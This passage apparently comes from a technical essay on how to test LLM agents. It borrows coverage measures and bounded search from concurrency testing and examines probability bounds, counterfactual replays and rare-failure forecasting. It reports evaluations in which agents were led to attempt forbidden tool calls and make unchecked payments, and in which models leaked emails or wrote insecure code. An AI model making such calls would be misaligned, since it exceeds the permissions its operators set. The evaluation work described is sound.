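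Agents produce several distinct action sequences even on short tasks. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agents with only three tools, which let them search, read a document and give an answer. Over ten runs of the same question, the average number of distinct action sequences ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Questions that took more steps also produced more sequences. These runs averaged four to five steps, while coding runs in the same study averaged between 10 and 82, so most coding runs probably followed a unique sequence.

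Ma and colleagues provide a rough test of these rules. They ran agents with three models on three benchmarks, ten times per task, measured how consistent the runs were under each rule, and checked whether consistency predicted success. The table gives the probability that a task the agent usually solves has more consistent runs than one it usually fails, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the rule compares | Average score |
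|---|---|
| Exact sequence of actions | 0.632 |
| Sequence of tool names, allowing partial matches | 0.674 |
| Set of action types used | 0.680 |
| Arguments of tool calls at the same step | 0.729 |
| Actions taken from the same state | 0.811 |

On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps, the exact-sequence rule was no better than guessing, probably because nearly all ten runs of every task were different, so the count hardly varied. Whether arguments matter also depends on the tools. In the household tasks, "go to" made up 41 to 60 per cent of steps, so a rule that ignored the destination lost a lot of information. In AppWorld, the agents used around 200 differently named functions, and names alone did slightly better.

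These results support comparing states, but they do not show that the merged runs would behave the same way afterwards. A tester could treat the match as approximate and measure the error. Suppose two contexts differ only in the order of two file reads, and the probability of any set of next actions differs between them by at most ε. If the same limit holds at each of the T steps that follow, and the tools respond identically, the probability of any final outcome differs by at most T · ε.

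With ε = 0.01 and 20 steps left, the failure rates could differ by up to 20 percentage points, though the real difference may be far smaller. That limit is too loose to be useful for the refund agent's unchecked payment, which has a probability of only 0.1 per cent. To measure the real difference, the tester can continue many times from each context and compare the failure rates. By the formula for comparing two versions of an agent, telling 10 per cent from 20 per cent takes about 215 continuations from each context, but telling 0.1 per cent from 0.2 per cent takes about 26,000. Checking approximate equivalence is therefore practical for common failures but takes far more continuations for rare ones.

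### Counting small events instead of whole runs

Thread testers often avoid the problem by counting small events, such as one thread waiting for another. The program's code limits which events are possible, so the list is finite. Lecture slides from KAIST, a South Korean university, sort eight such measures into those for synchronisation operations, such as taking a lock, and those for access to shared data (*Code Coverage-based Testing of Concurrent Programs*). Yu, Narayanasamy and colleagues (2012), in *Maple*, count larger patterns, which they call interleaving idioms. The agent counterparts in the table are suggestions.

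| Thread measure | What it counts | Possible agent counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking, blocked | Locks at which one thread has held up another | Locks or approvals at which an agent has had to wait |
| Blocked-pair, follows, sync-pair | Pairs of places in the code that have competed for a lock or used it in turn | Pairs of tool calls by different agents that have used the same resource in turn |
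| LR-Def | Whether a read has returned the thread's own value or another thread's | Whether an agent has acted on data it wrote itself or on data from another agent |
| Def-Use, PSet | Pairs of conflicting accesses, such as a write and the read that returned its value | Pairs of a tool result and a later call that used it |
| Maple's idioms | Short ordering patterns, such as one thread's write between another thread's read and write | Another agent's edit between a read and a write, or a payment with no policy check before it |

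Such measures can miss the lost update in the shared counter. Each thread's read can return either the starting value or the value that the other thread wrote, which gives four pairs to cover. In schedule 1, A reads the starting value and B reads A's result. In schedule 2, B reads the starting value and A reads B's result. These two runs cover all four pairs, and both give the right total. The update is lost only if both reads return the starting value in the same run, and covering each pair does not require that combination. A tester who covers the ordering pattern in which B's write falls between A's read and A's write sees the failure, because every such schedule loses an update.

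Other coverage measures are also based on how concurrency bugs arise. *MAP-Coverage* (2019) counts memory-access patterns because bugs are often associated with particular patterns. In *Coverage Metrics for Saturation-Based and Search-Based Testing of Concurrent Software*, Křena, Letko and Vojnar argue that most earlier measures reflect concurrent behaviour poorly. They derive new ones from the analyses that tools use to detect synchronisation errors.

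These measures can also guide a search. Maple records the patterns it has tested, predicts which others are possible, and controls the threads to produce them. *Coverage Guided Systematic Concurrency Testing* (Wang, Said and Gupta, 2011) learns from good runs which orders of shared accesses are normal, then selects schedules that depart from those orders.

Counting patterns of tool calls is just as easy. An agent with seven tools has 49 possible pairs of consecutive calls and 343 possible triples, few enough to list. But one of the refund agent's pairs, a payment straight after the order lookup, should never happen. If no test covers this pair, the agent may be safe or the tests may have missed the fault. With threads, Maple can try to settle the question by forcing the missing pattern, but forcing a tool call does not show that the model would ever choose it.

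### Measures proposed for agents

According to Huo and colleagues, there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent has been tested enough. Developers rely on project-specific habits, such as sampling trajectories, grouping similar requests or setting an acceptable failure rate.

AgentAssay, the testing tool by Bhardwaj, offers five measures.

| Measure | How AgentAssay calculates it |
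|---|---|
| Tools | Tools used, divided by tools available |
| Decision paths | Distinct sequences of actions and tool names seen, divided by an estimate of how many exist |
| States | 1 − e<sup>−s/λ</sup>, where s is the number of distinct simplified states seen and λ is the number expected |
| Boundaries | Share of extreme argument values tried, such as zero or an empty list |
| Models | Language models tested, divided by models the agent should support |

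Tool coverage is easy to calculate but also easy to satisfy. The refund agent uses all three of its tools on its first good run, so it reaches 100 per cent long before anyone sees an unchecked payment. State coverage depends heavily on λ. The same set of runs, reaching 50 different states, scores 63 per cent if λ is 50 and 92 per cent if λ is 20. Bhardwaj acknowledges that choosing λ requires some testing.

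Boundary coverage comes from ordinary software testing and needs no rule for comparing whole runs. It is difficult mainly because the agent chooses the arguments, so the tester has to find requests that lead it to the extreme values. Model coverage is useful for a developer who plans to offer several models, but it does not measure how thoroughly each one was tested.

Bhardwaj combines the five measures into a geometric mean, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. Smaller gaps lower the score much less. If a tester tries only one of five intended models but scores 100 per cent on the other four measures, the overall score is still 72 per cent.

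For systems with several agents, *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) counts the connections that developers have declared. For example, an airline's customer service system has three agents and two tools. Its specification lists two permitted uses of a tool, four forbidden uses, and four ways for one agent to hand a conversation to another. Together with the three agents, these make 13 items to cover.

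A language model writes a customer message for each item and has up to five attempts to produce the intended behaviour. Across ten systems, this covered about 70 per cent of the permitted tool uses. It also led agents to attempt 23 of 248 forbidden uses, which the evaluation could recognise as failures because the specification defined what should never happen. The researchers ran the evaluation only once, on the small model GPT-4.1 mini. Five attempts can also miss a frequent failure. An agent that made a forbidden call in response to 45 per cent of such messages would still have a 5 per cent chance of making none in five attempts.

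An agent's harness is ordinary code, so the usual coverage measures apply to it unchanged. Some of its branches depend on the model's output, such as the one that handles a request for a tool that does not exist. A test can supply a made-up response and check which branch runs. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined how well existing tests cover these branches. Of the 165 conditions that handle tool calls, the tests tried every outcome of 63 and never reached 64. They fully covered 15 of the 30 conditions that enforce policies. Developers could therefore improve the testing of many agents considerably without running a model.

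### Coverage of written instructions

Many agents work from skills, which are documents of reusable instructions, for example on how to edit a spreadsheet. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) measure how many of these instructions a set of runs tests. They rewrite each testable instruction as a condition and a required action, such as "when adding calculated values to a spreadsheet, use Excel formulas". A run covers an instruction if its condition arises, which here means that the agent adds a calculated value. The agent then passes if it uses formulas and fails if it does the calculation elsewhere and pastes in the result.

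This avoids comparing whole runs, because it only checks whether a condition arose. But the check requires judging text, so the researchers used a language model to do it. On 359 sampled cases, two people agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether a run covered an instruction, and the model agreed with the human labels 89 per cent of the time.

Tan and colleagues applied the measure to SkillsBench, a benchmark with 87 tasks and 202 associated skills, which yielded 4,283 distinct instructions. They tested five combinations of agent and model and ran every task three times.

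| Agent and model | Tasks solved | Instructions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 53.3% | 43.6% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 52.9% | 38.7% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.2% | 45.5% |
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 37.6% | 41.6% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.0% | 43.7% |

Across the five combinations, higher coverage did not go with a higher success rate. Claude Code solved more than half of the tasks but had the lowest coverage, while the combination with the highest coverage solved only 40 per cent. Within each combination, successful runs covered more instructions than unsuccessful ones, by 10 percentage points on average. This could be because unsuccessful runs more often stop early or go wrong before the later instructions apply. The difference does not show that tests with higher coverage find more faults.

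The verdicts on covered instructions may be more useful than the coverage figure. Even in successful runs, the agents followed only 73 per cent of the instructions that applied. The violations, like the refund agent's skipped check, don't show in the final result. Some of these apparent violations are probably the judge's mistakes, because it agreed with people only 82 per cent of the time when it also had to decide whether the agent had passed.

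Tan and colleagues then put more emphasis on instructions that the agents had broken and that seemed to have contributed to a failure. When the failed tasks were rerun, the agents solved 16 per cent on average. The researchers compared this result with a single failed run rather than with reruns that lacked the added emphasis. Agents often solve a task on a second attempt anyway, so the emphasis may explain only part of the improvement.

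### Estimating what nobody has seen

Path coverage needs an estimate of how many paths exist. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method for this from ecology, where researchers use the animals they have caught in a forest to estimate how many species remain undiscovered. In the same way, a tester can treat each kind of behaviour as a species and each run as a catch.

The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, gives the probability that the next catch is a new species. If f<sub>1</sub> species have appeared exactly once in n catches, the estimate is

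f<sub>1</sub> / n.

To see why, suppose a tester sets aside one of the n runs. If no other run took the same path, its path is new compared with the rest. This is true of f<sub>1</sub> of the n runs, so f<sub>1</sub>/n is a reasonable estimate of how often a further run will take a new path. The estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n, so with 100 runs the typical error is less than ten percentage points.

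The Chao1 estimator gives the total number of species. If d species have appeared, of which f<sub>1</sub> appeared once and f<sub>2</sub> twice, the estimate is

d + f<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> / (2f<sub>2</sub>).

When many species have appeared twice, it suggests that the catches are starting to repeat and few species remain unseen. Ecologists usually treat Chao1 as a lower limit because it can miss a large number of very rare species. AgentAssay uses it as the total number of paths when calculating path coverage.

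Suppose that 100 runs of an agent give 95 distinct paths, of which 92 appeared once, two appeared twice and one appeared four times. Good-Turing estimates a 92 per cent chance that the next run will take an unseen path. Chao1 estimates that there are 95 + 92<sup>2</sup>/4, or about 2,200, paths in total, so the runs covered about 4.3 per cent of them. Yet the same 100 runs are enough to estimate the pass rate to within ten percentage points at 95 per cent confidence.

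These figures are compatible because a path can be new without being likely to fail. Nearly every run in the example took a path that no other run took, so the pass rate already measures how well the agent does on new paths. If 83 of the 92 one-off paths succeeded, another new path should succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

The Chao1 figure is also unstable. If two of the runs with one-off paths had instead taken the same path, f<sub>2</sub> would be 3 and the estimate would fall to about 1,440. With one fewer matching pair, it would rise to about 4,500. Bhardwaj notes that coverage can even fall as testing continues. If the next run takes a new path, the number of paths seen rises from 95 to 96, but the estimated total rises from 2,211 to 2,258, so coverage drops slightly.

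Path coverage is therefore a poor target for an agent like this one. Even if there were only 2,211 paths, all equally likely, covering them all would take about 18,000 runs on average. At Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 for a complex run, those runs would cost between $90,000 and $275,000. One run on each path would still not be enough, because the same sequence of tools can succeed with one set of arguments and fail with another.

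A tester can also increase the number of paths without testing the agent any better. In Mehta's experiments, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average from 2.3 to 3.3 distinct sequences per five runs, with no change in accuracy. Agents also tend to be less accurate on questions where they take many paths. Depending on the model, an agent was right 82 to 87 per cent of the time when it took at most two paths over ten runs of a question, but only 41 to 65 per cent of the time when it took four or more. Much of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more paths and more errors.

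Böhme's approach also gives a limit on the remaining risk. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no test has exposed an error, the first error would be a new species, so the chance of finding one on the next test is at most the chance of finding anything new. In the example, recording paths makes this limit much less useful. If all 100 runs had passed, it would be 92 per cent, whereas the 3/n rule, which uses only passes and failures, gives 3 per cent.

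Coarser species lower the estimate. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to sort agents' behaviour into categories such as "keeps acting without diagnostic checks". As the system reads more trajectories, it adds fewer new categories and eventually none. On three benchmarks, it ended with 13 to 20 categories, which matched between 74 and 91 per cent of the failure types that human experts had identified. The levelling off is partly built in, because the system merges a new category into an existing one whenever they seem compatible, and a rare fault could be lost this way.

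When there are few species, the tester has to rely on ordinary counting. Suppose the refund agent makes an unchecked payment once in a thousand runs. A hundred runs will probably show every other pair of consecutive tool calls many times but miss this one. Good-Turing then estimates that the next run has no chance of showing a new pair, when the true chance is 0.1% and the missing pair is the fault. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), which looks for unsafe tool calls that existing safety benchmarks miss, likewise finds that larger budgets widen coverage but cannot make it complete in practice.

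### Does higher coverage find more failures?

For multithreaded programs, Hong and colleagues (2014) found that the eight coverage measures from the KAIST slides, and six combinations of them, predict how well a set of runs detects faults, with moderate to strong correlations. According to the slides, the experiments compared randomly chosen sets of runs with sets chosen to reach full coverage.

No coverage measure for agent trajectories has comparable support. Bhardwaj states as a proposition that higher coverage should find at least as many faults, and cites experiments as confirmation. But Bhardwaj reports only how much token use, cost and response time vary in those experiments, and is still preparing tests with deliberately introduced faults. Tan and colleagues compare coverage with success, not with the number of faults that different sets of tests find. Kahani and Bagherzadeh found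 failures but did not check whether the same number of ordinary requests would have found as many.

The closest positive result comes from *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026), which uses a language model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of a text) to estimate how much of a written task description a set of tests covers. Tests designed to raise this measure found over 30 per cent more faults than tests designed to raise code coverage. However, the faults were in programs that a model had written from the description. Such programs can be rerun without a model, so the result may not hold for agents that make new choices on every run.

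An experiment like the one by Hong and colleagues could answer the question for agents. Researchers would plant known faults, draw many sets of runs, and check whether the sets with higher coverage expose more faults. The sets would have to be the same size, because extra runs raise both coverage and the number of failures found, even if coverage itself makes no difference. The faults would also have to be fairly common. If a fault appeared once in a thousand runs, fewer than one in ten sets of 100 runs would contain a failure.

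## Do agent failures need only a few unusual choices?

Bounded search works on threads because many concurrency bugs need only a few interruptions. It would work on agents if most of their failures also needed only a few unusual choices. The tester would first let the agent take its most probable choice at every step, then try runs with one deviation, then runs with two.

### A failing run almost always exists

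In a threaded program, one failing schedule is reason enough to fix the code. By that standard, nearly every agent is faulty, because its model gives every token some probability, however small. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(t<sub>1</sub> … t<sub>n</sub>) = P(t<sub>1</sub>) · P(t<sub>2</sub> | t<sub>1</sub>) · … · P(t<sub>n</sub> | t<sub>1</sub> … t<sub>n−1</sub>).

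Every token has a positive probability, so the sampler can produce any finite text, including a tool call that refunds the wrong customer. But if that call takes 20 tokens and each has a probability of one in 10,000, the call has a probability of 10<sup>−80</sup>, so it will never happen in practice.

Many samplers truncate the model's probabilities so that they never draw the least probable tokens, which makes some texts impossible. But several tokens usually remain at many positions, so there are still far too many possible runs to check.

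A customer cares about the total probability of all failing runs, which can be large even though each run is extremely improbable. If every token had a probability of 90 per cent, one particular run of 5,000 tokens would have a probability of about 10<sup>−229</sup>, whether it succeeded or failed. A useful bound for agents therefore has to include both the number of runs it covers and their total probability.

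### Counting deviations

A tester can count an agent's runs in the way that delay bounding counts schedules. The default is the model's most probable action at each step, and any other action is a deviation. Suppose that a run has 30 steps with three options each. There are C(30, c) ways to choose which c steps deviate, and each of those steps has two alternatives to the default, so the number of trajectories with exactly c deviations is

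C(30, c) · 2<sup>c</sup>.

This gives one trajectory with no deviations, 60 with one and 1,740 with two. The last column of the table is for an agent that deviates with probability 0.1 at each step.

| Deviations allowed | Trajectories | Share of the agent's runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4% |
| 1 | 61 | 18% |
| 2 | 1,801 | 41% |
| 3 | 34,281 | 65% |
| 6 | about 43 million | 97% |
| 30 | about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 100% |

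An agent that takes its usual choice nine times in ten deviates three times on average in a run of 30 steps. Testing only trajectories with at most two deviations cuts their number from about 200 trillion to 1,801, but those 1,801 account for only 41 per cent of the agent's runs. This share depends heavily on how predictable the agent is and how long it runs. A bound of two deviations would cover 99.7 per cent of 30-step runs if the agent deviated at only one step in a hundred, but about 3 per cent of 66-step runs if it deviated at one step in ten.

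For finding common failures, ordinary runs are more useful than the same number of bounded-search runs. If 1,801 ordinary runs all pass, the 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the agent's failure rate is below 0.17 per cent. A bounded search of the same size would leave untested the 59 per cent of the agent's behaviour that falls outside the bound, even if every run passed.

Bounded search does better on rare failures that are close to the default. The refund agent's unchecked payment is one deviation away. With three steps and three options at each, a search that allows at most one deviation finds the payment within seven runs, whereas a tester needs about 3,000 ordinary runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can also calculate how often the agent would make that choice by itself, by multiplying the choice's 0.1 per cent probability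 by the share of runs that reach that step.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a choice. If each token is one, a run of 5,000 tokens with three options per token has 10,001 trajectories with at most one deviation and about 50 million with at most two, and many of them differ only in wording. Counting tool calls instead avoids this but makes the default harder to find. Suppose the agent pays the customer in its most probable response, which has a probability of 20 per cent, and checks the policy in eight others, which have 10 per cent each. A tester who took the most probable response as the default would choose payment, although the agent checks the policy 80 per cent of the time. The tester could instead sample perhaps twenty responses at each step, group them by tool call and take the largest group as the default. A default run of 30 steps would then take 600 model calls.

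A simple count also treats all deviations alike, even though choosing an action with a probability of 49 per cent over one with 51 per cent is not unusual. Trying texts from most to least probable avoids this problem.

### Searching the most probable text first

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do this for the responses of a single model. Their tool, which they released in December 2025 and have since revised, computes limits on the probability that a response passes a given check. It works as follows:

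1. Start with an empty response. The probability of passing lies somewhere between 0 and 1.
2. Take the most probable text that the search has not yet dealt with.
3. If the text is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of each possible next token, and add all the extended texts to the list.
4. If the text is complete, apply the check and record whether it passes.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every text left on the list has a probability no higher than a chosen tolerance, or the budget runs out.

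The lower limit is the total probability of the responses that passed, and the upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of those that failed. Suppose the refund agent names its next tool in one token, with probabilities of 99 per cent for the policy check, 0.1 per cent for the payment and 0.9 per cent for all other tokens. One model call gives these probabilities. If the policy check then passes its test and the payment fails, the probability of a safe choice lies between 99 and 99.9 per cent. Unlike a 95 per cent confidence interval, these limits do not have a 5 per cent chance of missing the true probability.

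Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no search of this kind can reach a given tolerance with fewer model calls than BEAVER. Every such search has to extend all the unfinished texts above the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only those.

The evaluation compared BEAVER with a tool that samples complete responses, using five open-weight models and 300 prompts for each of three tasks. A prompt counted as risky if the model's response would fail the check more than 10 per cent of the time.

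| Task | Longest response | Prompts certified as risky | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking real email addresses | 16 tokens | About as many as sampling | 13 times fewer |
| Completing code insecurely | 32 tokens | 1.2 times as many | 1.5 times fewer |
| Continuing a text offensively | 32 tokens | 7.6 times as many | 4.4 times fewer |

The comparison favours BEAVER because the sampling tool's results must also be certain, so it counts only the probability of the distinct responses it has drawn. An ordinary tester who saw seven offensive responses out of ten could conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate was above 10 per cent. Ten responses take at most 320 model calls, one per token, while BEAVER averaged between 447 and 595 calls per prompt on four of the five models.

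BEAVER leaves a lot of probability unresolved even with such short responses. On the offensive-text task, the average gap between the upper and lower limits ranged from 22 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. On the code task, BEAVER could not classify 694 of the 1,500 combinations of model and prompt as either risky or safe. Even a 22-point gap is far too wide to detect a failure as rare as the unchecked payment.

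Longer responses make this worse. If every token has a probability of 90 per cent, the probability of even the most probable text falls below 0.001, the tolerance used in these two tasks, after 66 tokens. The search would then stop before completing any longer response, and if all responses were longer, the limits would still be 0 and 1.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) instead reduces the number of options at each position. Its tool, LLMCHECKER, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a limit k. It puts the rest into one end state that it doesn't explore further. A standard model checker then computes exact probabilities for the part that remains.

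In one test, several models continued "The player won because" by five tokens, with a threshold of 0.8 and at most 15 tokens per position. The test produced about 255,000 states for Mistral-7B and took more than 13 hours. LLMCHECKER found a 3.65 per cent chance that the text would lean towards men and a 0.3 per cent chance that it would lean towards women. Gemma-7B was much more predictable after this opening, so its test produced only 94 states and took seven seconds. In another test, Gemma-7B had a 33 per cent chance of continuing the first words of *Lolita* with something close to the original, compared with 6 per cent for the smaller Gemma-2B.

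The longest outputs in these tests had ten tokens. To reach that length, Gross and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.6 and kept at most three tokens per position. With that threshold at ten positions, the guaranteed share of the total probability is at most 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or 0.6 per cent, although the tool often keeps more. LLMCHECKER's results are exact for the outputs it keeps, but a failure could be among those it discards.

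Both tools are therefore far from testing whole agent runs, which can contain thousands of tokens. They also examine only text, but an agent's later choices depend on what its tool calls return.

BEAVER's probability limits may be more useful at a single choice point. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and applied BEAVER only to the answer that followed each chain. In the code task, some chains contained a draft that passed the security check. BEAVER still certified the final answer as risky for 22 per cent of those chains with one model and 49 per cent with another. A tester could do the same with an agent by sampling its reasoning after the order lookup and then computing limits on the probability that the next tool call is a payment. This requires the model's token probabilities, so Wadhwa and colleagues restrict their method to open-weight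 models and to developers testing their own models.

### Where the decisive tokens are

Studies of single responses give some support to the idea that a few choices matter most. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for forking tokens, where sampling a different token leads to a very different outcome. At each token position in an answer written by GPT-3.5, they substituted the other probable tokens one at a time and had the model finish the answer many times. They then used a statistical test to find where the distribution of final answers changed abruptly.

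They found many of these forking tokens across seven tasks. On one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the model's most likely answer until the 34th token, when the probability shifted sharply to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forking tokens were punctuation marks.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows three cases from school mathematics in which a small Llama model fails on its default path. Each time, the most probable token is a comma, a full stop or "The", and the solution that follows leaves out part of the problem. The second- or third-ranked token leads to the right answer. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common the pattern is, but they show that a failure may need no deviation from the default path, in which case a single default run would find it.

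A tester who searches only the tokens the model was uncertain about may miss decisive ones. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports that uncertainty often reflects only the choice of wording. A model may assign similar probabilities to two phrases that mean the same thing, or a high probability to a step that is wrong.

The researchers took one solution to a competition problem, divided it at 128 line breaks, and had the model continue 16 times from each to estimate its chance of reaching the right answer. At eight of the line breaks, that chance changed by at least 25 percentage points. They then used two methods to choose ten places each to branch. The method based on token uncertainty put six branches where the model was already certain to succeed. The other method interrupted the model at the line breaks to ask for its final answer, and branched where the answer shifted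 most. This second method's branches captured 3.6 times as much of the change in the chance of success. Across four models and two sets of questions, the uncertainty method did only about as well as choosing line breaks without looking at the text.

Eight decisive points would be few for a long solution, but if a failure required several of them to go wrong, a search limited to one or two unusual choices would miss it. The true number may also be lower, because with 16 continuations from each point, the measured success rate can change by 25 percentage points by chance when the true rate is near one half.

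*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) had more success using a model's uncertainty to choose where to branch. Its method has the model write the first 2,048 tokens of a solution by default, returns to the token where the model was least confident, and samples 32 continuations from there. With one Qwen model, a majority vote over these continuations solved 81.8 per cent of a set of competition problems, compared with 80.1 per cent for 32 solutions sampled from the beginning. The method also used 30 per cent fewer tokens, though part of that saving comes from writing the shared beginning only once. The result is weak evidence that the chosen token was decisive, because the continuations could also differ at every later token.

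Where the forks occur may also depend on the model's training. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) compared training methods on a financial task and found that the forking tokens were often general connectives such as "but" and "because" under some methods, and task-related words under another. A tester therefore can't assume that a list of risky tokens from one model will work for another.

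### Changing one decision in an agent's run

For agents, a project that produces training data comes closest to a bounded search. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, wanted examples of good and bad decisions made in the same situation. They collected them as follows:

1. Let the agent complete a task, always taking the most probable token.
2. Select up to ten decision points along this run, each a complete response that may contain a tool call.
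3. At each point, restore the simulated environment and sample two alternative decisions.
4. After each alternative, let the agent continue with the most probable token at every position.
5. Check automatically whether each run achieved the goal.

This takes at most 21 runs per task and amounts to a search with one deviation, although it tries only some of the possible deviations. It produced 1,150 pairs of decisions in which one led to success and the other to failure. Training the agent further on these pairs raised its scores on three benchmarks by 2 to 3 points, so at least some of the decisions probably mattered.

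The pairs show that a single decision can determine the outcome, but not how often this happens, because Yuan and colleagues do not report how many of the alternatives left the outcome unchanged. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because each decision had only one continuation, and Luan and colleagues found that continuations can vary even at temperature 0.

Canale and Soulis (2026) control for this kind of luck in *ReplayRCA*. They built a simulated back office in which agents handle refunds, orders and stock, and collected 62 failed runs with an average of 66 steps. Another model read each failed run and proposed a replacement for one action. The researchers restored the environment to that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue five times. For comparison, they did the same with the agent's original action.

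With the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, the agents succeeded in 55.8 per cent of continuations after the replacement, compared with about 4.5 per cent after the original action. In 27 of the 62 cases, all five continuations succeeded. One agent had calculated a customer's refunds but sent an incomplete email about them, and a corrected email was enough to complete the task.

Five of the failures had no successful continuation from any model. The other 57 each had at least one, but this does not show that one changed action could repair them, because the agent may have recovered by luck. When the researchers selected the failures, the average chance of an agent recovering by itself was 3.5 per cent. At that rate, 65 continuations would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one success.

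### Repairing a failure is not the same as causing it

Even a perfect repair score would not show that failures need only one unusual choice. The lost update on the shared counter needs two ordering constraints, but reversing either one prevents it. Similarly, an agent may fail only when it makes three unusual choices in the same run, and undoing any one of them may prevent the failure.

The failures that Canale and Soulis selected are also weak evidence about rare deviations. They kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and usually failed again when restarted from the original run. Such failures are part of the agent's normal behaviour, so many of them may need no deviation from the default. Of the 124 failures they retried, only 78 met the first condition. For a stronger agent, which solved 92 per cent of its tasks on the first attempt, only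 three failures met that condition, and restarting the agent usually fixed those. Stronger agents' failures may therefore depend more on unusual choices, and this selection leaves out such failures.

Other research on agent failures often assumes one decisive step. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines it as the earliest step where a single correction would turn failure into success, but allows for failures with no such step. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step at a time and reruns the rest of the task to find small repairs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs a language model to find the single critical step, so the model will name one step even if the failure needed three.

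*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a data set, Who&When Pro, whose 12,326 labels come from replaying runs with one inserted error, so every failure in it has one known cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also had language models review 41 papers on agent failures. Two counts found one and three papers, respectively, in which researchers restored an agent's state partway through a run and let the same agent continue.

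### An experiment to measure the number of deviations

Nobody appears to have measured how many deviations it takes to cause an agent's ordinary failures. Counting the differences between failed and successful runs would greatly overestimate the number, because one deviation changes the context for every later step. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web agent's first choice, forcing it to pick another. At each of the next three steps, the agent chose the same page element as in the original run only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. After a single deviation, nearly every later action may differ, even if the agent always takes its most probable choice.

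An experiment would have to compare each choice with the default in the same context. It could use an open-weight agent and tasks that a program can check:

1. Run each task by default. If the agent fails, the failure needs no deviations.
2. On the remaining tasks, run the agent with its normal sampling settings until there are 200 failures. For each step, record the chosen action and the default action.
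3. Restart each failed run with only some of its deviations and take the default action everywhere else.
4. Find the smallest set of deviations that still makes the run fail. The size of this set is the number the failure needs.
5. Report what share of the failures needs at most one deviation, at most two, and so on.

If the agent fails on one run in ten, step 2 takes about 2,000 runs. Three deviations in a failed run form eight subsets, but the tester already knows the results for all three and for none, which leaves six new runs per failure, or about 1,200 in total. This assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same context and that the tester can restore the environment exactly. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 states without their random-number positions, between 9 and 20 behaved differently from the original run, depending on how often the simulated tools failed.

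Some combinations of deviations would be impossible to test. For example, if undoing an earlier deviation means the agent never looks up an order, it can't later misread that order. The tester would have to report how often this happens, since leaving these cases out could make failures seem to need more deviations than they do.

If most failures needed only one or two deviations, bounded search would be worth using for agents. But this result would apply mainly to common failures, since collecting 200 cases of a fault that occurs once in a thousand runs would take about 200,000 runs. Rare failures can also differ widely in how many deviations they need. A failure that needs one choice with a probability of 0.001 is as rare as one that needs three choices with a probability of 0.1 each. In the 30-step example, a bounded search would reach the single choice within 61 runs but might need 34,281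 to reach the combination of three.

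## What can repeated runs of an agent not show?

A set of clean runs puts an upper limit on an agent's failure rate only if failures are common enough to appear, the test requests resemble real ones, the agent behaves as it would in use, and the grader detects failures. More runs help with the first condition but do little for the others.

### One run in a million

A tester needs about three million runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million runs, according to the detection formula for repeated runs. In a service with a million runs a day, the failure would occur about once a day. Three million complex runs would cost between $15 million and $45 million at Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 each.

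Whether this limit matters depends on the harm a failure would do. A shop can tolerate one wrong refund a day, and it can test its agent in real use if it notices the mistakes and can reverse them. A company whose agent might delete a production database can't take that risk. For such failures, researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate without waiting for one to happen.

### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

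Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that some requests are far more likely than others to cause a failure. They call the chance that a given request produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. A single run shows only a pass or a failure, but the elicitation probability is informative even if every run passes. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n reaches or exceeds. The forecast works as follows:

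1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each request in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of requests scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer requests and convert the scores back into probabilities.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−8</sup>, and one in 1,000 has at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent halves as n grows tenfold. If this continues, one request in 10,000 reaches 10<sup>−2</sup> and one in 100,000 reaches 10<sup>−1</sup>. A test of 1,000 requests would probably produce no failures, but the trend predicts that a service with 100,000 requests will receive one on which the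 model fails about one time in ten.

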